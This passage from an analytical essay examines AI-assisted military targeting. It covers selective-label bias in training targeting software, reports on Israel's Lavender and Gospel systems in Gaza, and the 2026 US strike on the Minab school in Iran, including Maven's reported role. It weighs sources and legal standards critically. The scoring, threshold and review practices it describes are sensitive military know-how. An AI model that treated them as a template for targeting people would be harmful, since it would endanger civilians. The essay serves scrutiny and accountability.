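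For the nominations that reached a reviewer, the gap may be small. Suppose investigators establish the truth about all 980 approved targets after the strikes and find that 900 were right. Even if they know nothing about the 20 rejected nominations, they can place the precision of all 1,000 between 90 and 92 percent. If reviewers had rejected 300, the range would be 30 percentage points wide. Rejecting more nominations therefore leaves more unknown. Unlike D'Amour's lender, however, a force can keep watching a man it has decided not to attack, and may learn whether he was a valid target.

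The people the program never nominated are a larger problem. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* uses the term "propensity score" for the chance that a true case receives a label. Its example is a patient whose income and symptoms affect whether they see a doctor and are diagnosed. A fighter whose habits do not match the profile has a propensity score close to zero, because no reviewer will see their name. Statistical corrections commonly give more weight to rarely labelled cases, but they cannot do this for cases that never appear.

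Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between reviewers. If similar cases go to strict and lenient reviewers more or less at random, the lenient reviewers' approvals show what happens in cases that strict reviewers would have rejected. In targeting, that would mean learning from strikes that a stricter officer would have stopped. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines recorded outcomes with experts' consistent decisions. The method did best in every simulation except in its "failure mode". Consistency among target reviewers would be a poor guide if they all consulted the same outdated database.

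Reviewers may also know things the program does not, such as a phone warning from a unit near the building. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives only a range of possible answers for such cases. An exact comparison between human and algorithm requires stronger assumptions about the missing outcomes.

### When the strike record is also a judgement

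After a strike, someone has to decide who the dead were, and the rule they use can determine the recorded result, whereas a lender can see whether a loan was repaid.

*Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times investigation, described how US officials counted deaths from drone strikes. As ProPublica summarises it, they in effect presumed that any military-age man killed in a strike was a combatant, unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. The Times reported that this allowed John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, to claim in June 2011 that there had been no collateral deaths for nearly a year. The CIA's counting troubled some administration officials outside the agency, one of whom called it "guilt by association" (reprinted in The Intercept, 2014). The account relied on unnamed officials,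 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence stated in 2016 that the government did not consider all military-age men near a target to be combatants.

Suppose a force applied such a rule to the 980 approved targets, and each strike killed only the person it was aimed at. Of the 80 people it attacked wrongly, 70 were men of military age whom no later intelligence cleared. The force would record 970 of the 980 dead as combatants (99 percent), when only 900 were (92 percent). Staff might then take the strike record as independent proof that the approvals were sound, even though those 70 men were counted as combatants because of their age and sex.

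The reports of this practice do not link it to targeting software, and they predate Project Maven, which began in 2017. The danger for a program trained on strike records is therefore still hypothetical.

### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback can also make a program more accurate, as the palm-tree corrections did. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that armed forces should feed assessments of damage and civilian harm back into the models that process intelligence. Without this feedback, a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions change. Sylvia found no indication that Israel was learning from its strikes in this way, but could not inspect its systems.

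Correction depends first on how staff record an approval. An approval shows that a reviewer allowed the strike, but only a later check against separate evidence can show that the target was right. In the invented case, a team investigated a random sample of 200 of the 980 approvals and found 16 wrong. The sample is a much smaller training set than the full 980, but it includes 16 of the program's mistakes, correctly labeled. To find the fighters the program missed, investigators would also need to check some rejected cases and some people it had not nominated.

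Staff need to record why they reject a nomination. "This is a bakery" is useful to a developer because it identifies a mistake, whereas "no aircraft available" has nothing to do with whether the nomination was right. If staff store both simply as rejections, the next version may learn to overlook a real rocket store.

Reports of civilian harm can supply evidence that neither the software nor the reviewer had. Someone has to receive the report, investigate it and trace the strike back to the nomination. The United States has cut resources for this kind of work. The absence of a report is weak evidence that no civilians were harmed, since families who have fled or lost their phones may be unable to make one.

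Approvals are available immediately, while investigations can take weeks, so a force that retrains every day on the labels it has will train mostly on approvals. It could keep updating its image detectors quickly, because anyone can check whether a photograph shows a palm tree, but wait for investigated cases before retraining a program that scores people.

### How practice changes the standard for control

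Approval records can change the reviewers' working conditions too. A headquarters that believes its software is right 98 percent of the time may decide that seven minutes per nomination is wasteful and assign fewer reviewers. Each reviewer then has less time per nomination, and after a year one minute may seem normal.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes a similar change over several decades. Bode distinguishes legal norms from social norms, which are often unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. From the 1960s, militaries automated air defence because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. Operators became supervisors who often had only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack. Loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target, later added uncertainty about where and when an attack would happen. Decision-support systems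 then brought software into earlier stages of targeting. Bode argues that a lower standard of human control emerged as states designed and used one system after another, without ever deliberately choosing it.

The Kargu-2, a Turkish-made munition, shows how hard it can be to tell what a human does in practice. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. STM then said that the munition's missions were performed entirely by an operator.

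Arguments about definitions can reinforce the trend. Horowitz and Scharre reject any standard of meaningful control that would rule out weapons already in uncontroversial use. That is a sensible test of whether a standard is practical, but if people repeat the test each time a new system becomes familiar, the standard can weaken without anyone arguing that it should.

Bode infers what forces consider appropriate from what they build and use, so the evidence for this is indirect. A ship's crew may accept having two seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile without thinking that two seconds is enough to decide whether to strike a house. Practice can also move towards more human control, as when the Royal Air Force had the Brimstone missile modified so that a person could select the target.

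In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) recommends that states specify what the humans are there to do, such as correct errors, preserve accountability or slow decisions down. Otherwise, Bode writes, the human in the loop risks being "ornamental". A headquarters that had assigned its reviewers to catch errors would need to know what share of errors they caught before cutting their review time from seven minutes to one, and the 98 percent approval rate does not measure that.

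## Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is the most disputed example of how little a human reviewer may do. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza using software that proposed targets. One intelligence officer later told journalists of spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The IDF says its rules require an analyst to examine every target independently. Sylvia (2025) points out in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF has not let outsiders inspect the systems. The evidence therefore consists of testimony, official statements and a few published numbers.

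### From a score to a strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical sites. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It also quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new machine generated 100 a day in the 2021 war. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes some of the algorithms involved. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets.

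Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war said that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely each person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). People familiar with Lavender told the Post that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phone or address, could raise a person's score.

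The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with him and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. The program learns from a small number of confirmed militants and looks for similar people among everyone else. Nobody has confirmed that the others are civilians, so the training data alone cannot show how many civilians the program flags.

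"Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered the family home. The officers described the steps in targeting a suspected junior fighter. Lavender gave him a score above the threshold, and an officer checked that he was male. Staff then entered his name into the tracking program and waited for an alert. They compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a permitted maximum, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night with the family inside. On several occasions, the air force bombed the house when the man was not there, because nobody had verified the alert in real time.

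The IDF gives a very different account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives, and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF (2024) described the procedure in a longer account, published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. According to that account, the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might research. The analyst must examine the basis of the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. Neither program may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

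In a Tel Aviv lecture, Colonel Yoav described ranking people by how similar they were to known militants, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that software predicts who is a militant. However, he was speaking about the 2021 war and may not have meant Lavender.

### How much support each claim has

| Claim | Source in the +972 reports | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel greatly speeds up the proposal of targets | Several officers | An IDF statement of November 2023 and Kochavi's interview |
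| Lavender scores people for membership | Several officers | Three people told the Post; the IDF denies it |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | None known; the IDF denies that a kill list exists |
| A sample put its accuracy at 90 percent | Officers, number not given | None known |
| The training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers | One person who worked with the data team | None known |
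| Staff lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One senior officer | None known |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Several officers | One person told the Post that this happened "at certain times"; the IDF says its rules require far more |
| This check took about 20 seconds | One senior officer | None known |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter | Two officers | Soldiers' testimony to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence and a New York Times report; the IDF says it assesses every strike individually |

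Apart from the claim about the Gospel's speed, almost everything in the table comes from anonymous sources, who had good reason to withhold their names because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. But readers cannot tell whether some of the Post's sources had already spoken to Abraham, so reports that agree may not be independent. The documentary *Naza*, released in September 2026, adds more testimony from soldiers, but Abraham co-directed it.

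No court or official inquiry appears to have published findings on how officers reviewed Lavender's output. South Africa's genocide case against Israel raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets.

### What the 90 percent means

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that it had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas (archived text in AI Incident Database, *‘Lavender’*, 2024). The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence.

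If the officers described the test correctly, it measured the list's precision, which was the right thing to measure. The sample was also large enough to be useful. With 300 names, for example, the true share of correct names would probably be between 86 and 93 percent. An error rate of 10 percent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong on it.

There are three reasons to think the real number was higher. The first is the word "affiliated", which could also cover police officers and other civilian employees of the Hamas government. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. The staff who checked the sample may have used an equally loose definition.

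The threshold also changed. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they were under constant pressure to produce more targets and attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough. A broader definition of an operative at times included police and civil defence workers. Precision measured at one threshold is weak evidence of precision at a lower one.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Israel's own estimate of Hamas's size. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, but +972 Magazine reported that Israel put the number of Hamas members in Gaza at about 30,000. Unless that estimate was too low, the longest list could be 90 percent right only if Lavender had found nearly every member of Hamas and more than 3,000 members of Islamic Jihad. The 37,000 more likely came from a looser setting than the one staff had tested.

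According to the IDF, none of this has to lead to a wrongful strike, because a name in the database is only a starting point for an analyst. A list with 3,700 wrong names would be a useful research tool if analysts then removed those names.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. told Abraham that each target took 20 seconds, that there were dozens a day, and that B. had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check consisted of listening to the person's voice to confirm that it was male. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed wings have no female members.

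This check could catch a case in which a fighter's wife was using his phone, but not one in which his son or brother had it, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of that second kind. The check could not catch any man whom the program had marked wrongly, even if the reviewer had spent five minutes on it.

Workload alone does not explain why the check was so short. Ninety checks of 20 seconds take half an hour, so an officer who did dozens a day could have spent longer on each, unless other duties filled the shift. The officers said they treated Lavender's output almost as an order and were not required to ask why a person had been selected, which suggests that their superiors had decided what to check.

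Some of the officers defended this decision. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another thought verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. B.'s argument has some force, because grief does not affect a program's score. But grief could have affected the people who chose the threshold, defined who counted as an operative and decided how many civilians they were willing to kill.

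The Post found much more variation, with analysts taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet proposals from both programs. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person familiar with the work thought it acceptable to halve the checks in wartime, but added that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

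Kahn and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels and rules of engagement that commanders had accepted. Their only source for this is the Post's investigation, which partly supports them. If some reviews took hours, 20 seconds cannot have been the norm for every target throughout the war. But the Post also reports that the male-only check sometimes happened, which partly confirms what Abraham's sources said.

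The second half of the footnote is better supported, but it does not contradict the first reports. If commanders decide that a score and a male voice are enough to approve a target, the rules of engagement will cause reviews to take only seconds.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts, which is that the IDF describes what it designed the tools and procedures to do, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The IDF's account, updated in October 2026, explains what the rules permit but not how often officers followed them. It still gives no review times, rejection rates or error rates.

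Elliott's own evidence of haste is weaker. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That is about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which is short for reviewing a strike on a house but much longer than 20 seconds. Staff had probably examined some of the sites before the war. In a reply to the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, adds that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. The 100 hours also came before the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists, so the figures are little evidence of how officers reviewed the names on them.

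The officers' testimony is also inconsistent about dates. Some said that the approval came about two weeks into the war and that most of Lavender's names entered the tracking programs a few weeks later. Another, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the order of events, so it is risky to treat any one account as a description of the whole campaign.

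### The profile, the review and the permitted deaths

A civilian could die because Lavender marked the wrong man, because the reviewer missed the error, or because the rules allowed the army to kill people near a correctly identified target. Based on the officers' own figures, the third appears to have caused more deaths, although public debate has concentrated on the first two.

In a hypothetical example, Lavender has marked one man in each of 1,000 houses, and 100 of these men are civilians. Four other civilians are in each of 500 houses, and 16 are in each of the other 500. Each group of houses includes 50 of the wrongly marked men. Every strike kills everyone in the house.

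| Permitted civilian deaths per strike | Wrong names that reviewers catch | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | None | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| 20 | All | 900 | 9,000 |
| 5 | None | 500 | 2,050 |
| 5 | All | 450 | 1,800 |

Perfect reviewers would reduce civilian deaths by about 11 percent, while the lower limit would reduce them by about 80 percent without any improvement in review. The exact figures depend on the invented households, but the reason for the difference applies more widely. If nine names in ten are right, most of the dead are relatives and neighbours of men the army intended to kill. One officer made the same point using the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians.

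The permitted number of civilian deaths changed during the war. B. said that it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when the whole family was at home, and later rose again. It was much higher for senior commanders. One source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. By comparison, the US general Peter Gersten said that the limit for a low-level commander in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero, and that allowing 15 deaths required special permission from the head of Central Command.

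A commander can apply a limit of this kind and still use judgement, for example by treating 15 as the point at which a strike needs higher approval and refusing a strike that would kill eight people to reach a minor fighter. According to an officer whom Abraham calls A., the limit was treated as permission instead, and "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." The IDF says it weighs military advantage against expected harm separately for every strike. If A. is right, many strikes were unlawful even though Lavender had identified the man correctly, because nobody asked whether killing him justified the other deaths.

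The limit also depended on an estimate of how many people were inside. A soldier told the Post about a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, in which analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were present, then divided that by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Because the result was an average for the district, a house with a whole family still inside could get a green light if most of the neighbours had fled.

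Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender systematically violates humanitarian law. The title of their interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, emphasizes choices that people made before any particular strike. Rehak's description of Lavender's data relies partly on journalists' investigations, so the legal conclusion depends on the accuracy of that reporting. Cox draws the opposite conclusion from the public record and considers it completely reasonable to think that the IDF cares deeply about the law and used technology to improve its targeting.

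The causes are also harder to separate than the example suggests, because the permitted number can only cause harm when there is a target to apply it to. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. Without Lavender, the same limits might have led to far fewer strikes on family homes. Sylvia concludes from the available information that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

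Yet much of the early bombing did not require scores for individuals. The IDF said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don’t care about targets."

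Ben Daniel argues that leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. If the newspaper reported it accurately, the exchange is good evidence of the demand for more strikes, but it also suggests that the demand might have been met by other means. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group, is more cautious, saying that the destruction might have been the same without AI and that nobody can know.

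### Judgement in the two accounts

Officers who followed the IDF's procedure exactly could meet the five-part test of meaningful judgement, but the procedure does not ensure that they would. The analyst must look at the sources behind a suggestion, but has to consult other sources only where they are "relevant". If every record behind a man's score came from a phone he was given by a cousin in Hamas, an analyst who read only those records, however carefully, would find that they supported the score. The procedure requires analysts to be trained but does not specify what they are taught about the programs' typical mistakes, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing a suggestion.

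It does better on the power to refuse and on responsibility. The analyst, the approving officer and the commander can each stop a target, and the commander answers for the strike. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets the software has proposed.

In the officers' account, the male-only check fails the test. B. had no independent evidence that the man was a fighter and no duty to look for any, and without such evidence more time would not have helped. The officers knew that phones changed hands and that the program confused police officers with fighters, so lack of understanding was not the main problem, but the check made no use of what they knew. Rejecting a man because his score seemed doubtful would have gone against something close to an order, and a member of the unit that produced targets said that superiors judged staff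 by how many targets they generated.

Accountability was also weak. One officer told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and only later saw this as a serious decision. Someone who does not expect to answer for such a decision has little reason to hesitate over any of the names.

Given the variation the Post describes, the answer probably differed from strike to strike. An analyst who spent five hours on a man and found two human sources who knew his role could pass on all five points, while a soldier who attacked on Lavender's prediction alone could not, even if both worked in the same week under the same written rules.

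Former senior officials told the Post that intelligence reports to the leadership did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the person who wrote the report knew. A commander who wanted to question the software's proposals more closely might not have known which ones they were.

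## Iran: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was easy to identify, unlike the men whom Lavender scored. It had been separate from the neighbouring military base for about ten years, and a US analyst had recognised it as a school in 2019. US officers still approved it as a military target.

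The US government has neither formally accepted responsibility nor published its investigation. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from satellite images, witnesses and officials who spoke anonymously.

### The morning and the death toll

According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, though many headlines called it a girls' school. The time of the strike is uncertain. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the provincial governor puts it at about 10:45, while a father says he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

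The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths, and state media at one point reported at least 175. Officials were careless with some figures. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records an announcement that "at least 110" schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. Iran also used the deaths for propaganda and kept most foreign journalists out. But Airwars reached a similar total by checking names, so the scale of the killing is not in serious doubt.

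### A record that nobody corrected

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's ruling system. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base from 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to the Post. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reprints the New York Times's findings of further changes. Watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field on it, and the walls were blue and pink.

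The US record of the site did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main US target database, in which every site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an office that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the campaign. Neither had much reason to look at the site often. The DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles.

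The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

One of these gaps reportedly led to the strike. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery did not spread widely enough and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

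Central Command's officers then created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data, which labelled the school a military target. It is less clear what kind of target they thought it was. One source told the Post that the record identified a factory, another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and later reports refer to a naval facility. The sources may each have known only some of the facts.

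### How the explanation changed

The New York Times published the first detailed account on 11 March. Citing officials and others briefed on the findings, it reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. These sources said investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that ordinary human error was the more likely cause. The inquiry had not yet established how the outdated information reached Central Command or why nobody had double-checked it.

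A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said human analysts would normally add a fixed compound like this one to a target list years before a war. This is good evidence of how the United States usually builds its lists, but weaker evidence of what happened in this case, because much of the account describes what staff would have done.

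The Los Angeles Times then explained why the record had stayed uncorrected after the analyst's note. Its account made the strike look like a communication failure, in which the people who approved the target had no warning that anything was wrong.

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, a finding Cohen repeats in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish news site, describes the warnings as automated. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew they could not rely on the records, even if they did not know about the school.

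Bloomberg published its own investigation in September, based on accounts from officials familiar with the unpublished Pentagon review. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the review identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. This contradicts the earlier reports less than it seems, because the officials who spoke in March were explaining where the error came from. AI could have helped an old human error get through the process without having caused it.

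The same month, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission's legal finding does not establish what software contributed.

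The official position has changed much less. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles, and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command came closest to an admission in May, when he said that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

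The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The report does not appear to have been officially released by early December. By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the strike in less than a month.

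### What is known about Maven's part

People familiar with the planning told the Post that Maven, with help from Claude, suggested and ranked targets for the campaign and supplied their coordinates. The faulty label, however, came from the DIA's database, a separate system.

No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. However, staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and another source did not know whether the school was one of them. Software may therefore have brought an old entry back to someone's attention, but this is unproven.

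Maven may also have made the old label more persuasive. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for Just Security, suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's codes without checking them, it could have given the error a "false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who saw the building on a current map, with precise coordinates and a priority, might assume that the label was equally current. But nobody has published what the officers saw on their screens.

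Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Bloomberg's report of compressed timelines and CNN's report of "expediency" fit this argument but don't prove it, because commanders can rush without software. "Heavy reliance" on AI could mean that staff trusted what Maven displayed, or only that Maven let them prepare more targets than they had time to check.

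The reports are also consistent with Maven having worked as intended. A system can retrieve a record, map it and pass the coordinates to a missile unit without error, and the missile can still hit a school if the record is wrong.

### What each reviewer could have seen

Several people had the chance to stop the strike. The table below shows the information each of them probably used, based on what officials have said about Minab and on normal US practice.

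| Who | What they probably had | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for the database entry | The old classification and old images | The 2019 note or a newer image |
| Central Command's target developers | The DIA's label | Fresh images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| Legal advisers | A file with the same label | Asking when anyone had last confirmed the building's use |
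| Reviewers in the last day or two | The target list and available images | Comparing new images with old ones, or searching a public map |
| The approving commander | The staff's recommendation and warnings about old data | Ordering new checks before approval |

The lawyers were especially poorly placed to catch the mistake. A legal adviser can object to bombing a school, but the file listed the building as a military site. As Orenstein points out, a legal review that starts from an outdated classification does not reveal the error. The adviser would have correctly applied the law to the building's former use.

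Albergotti argues that the last reviewers also had little reason for doubt unless they compared current photographs with older ones. The school still stood inside the outer wall of the military compound, so at a quick look it might have seemed to be another base building. But its sports field and three public entrances were visible. A reviewer who asked what the building was used for would have had a fair chance of noticing them, but one who only had to confirm that it was still at the listed coordinates would not.

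When everyone who approves a target relies on the same record, their approvals do not independently confirm it. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike killed three Chinese citizens. At Minab, too, people at Central Command may have assumed that the DIA had checked the building, while the DIA relied on Central Command to check what it received.

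The warnings about old data were different because they did not repeat the label. They showed that the records were poor evidence of how Iranian buildings were being used in 2026, although a commander could not have identified which building was a school from the warnings alone.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 0.2 percent of military sites become civilian each year. The chance that a site has changed after n years is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 0.2 percent after one year and about 1.4 percent after seven. A commander who approves 1,000 fixed targets from year-old records should expect about two of them to be civilian. With seven-year-old records, the number is about 14. The commander can't identify them without new evidence, but it would be unreasonable to assume that there are none.

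Vetting, which is optional, is the formal check for this kind of error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that the older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for this one.

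### Whether more automation would have saved the school

Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare satellite photographs taken years apart, and an internet search would have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag conflicts for a person to examine.

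The argument is convincing for this building. A public map would have been independent of the DIA's record, and software could run the check on every target. Under the practice Albergotti describes, reviewers request a computer comparison only after they notice an anomaly, so the check misses errors that nobody suspects. Software could also ease a staff shortage. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 there were barely enough people to fill the posts.

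The software would raise false alarms, because military bases also acquire new walls, sheds and car parks. If 10 of 1,000 old targets had become civilian, and the software flagged all 10 along with 300 genuine military sites, staff would have to examine 310 sites to find the 10. At half an hour each, that would take 155 hours, or about two working days for ten analysts. A force that has spent months planning a war can do this, but it would be much harder for staff who receive hundreds of new targets during the fighting.

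Public maps are also incomplete, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. A conflict between the map and the database should therefore start an investigation, not remove the target automatically.

Air Force Times gives a different reason for caution, citing the early tests in which Maven recognised objects less accurately than human analysts. Those results have limited relevance here because recognising objects differs from finding a school on a map or detecting a new wall.

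CNN's report raises a more serious problem for the case for automation. The databases apparently marked the intelligence as out of date, and the commanders went ahead anyway. A map check would have produced a more specific warning, and "this building is listed as a school" is harder to dismiss than "this record is old", but a commander in a hurry could have bypassed that too. The check would be reliable only if commanders could not strike a flagged target until someone had found and recorded new evidence, which is more a restriction on commanders than an improvement in software.

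### The duty to verify

Orenstein separates three questions that public debate often mixes up: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally liable.

The school was a civilian building, so an attack directed at it violated the principle of distinction on its face. The United States makes an allowance for commanders who reasonably and in good faith believe that a target is lawful, because they can act only on the information they have. Whether such a belief is reasonable depends on how well the target was checked. A belief based on a recent investigation may be reasonable even if it is wrong, but a belief based on a record that the commander had reason to think was obsolete is much harder to defend.

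Failure to verify a target is itself also a violation of the rule on precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Orenstein thinks the Minab strike broke this rule, because the building was fixed and commercial images showed its civilian use. US doctrine also expects targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources, not just accept an inherited code. A commander may therefore skip formal vetting, but must still verify the target by other means.

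A war crime is harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects *intentionally*. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Orenstein uses it as a guide to the way many U.S. allies see the law. If nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school, even gross negligence would not meet the treaty's standard of intent. A commander can also be responsible for subordinates' crimes, but only if the commander knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

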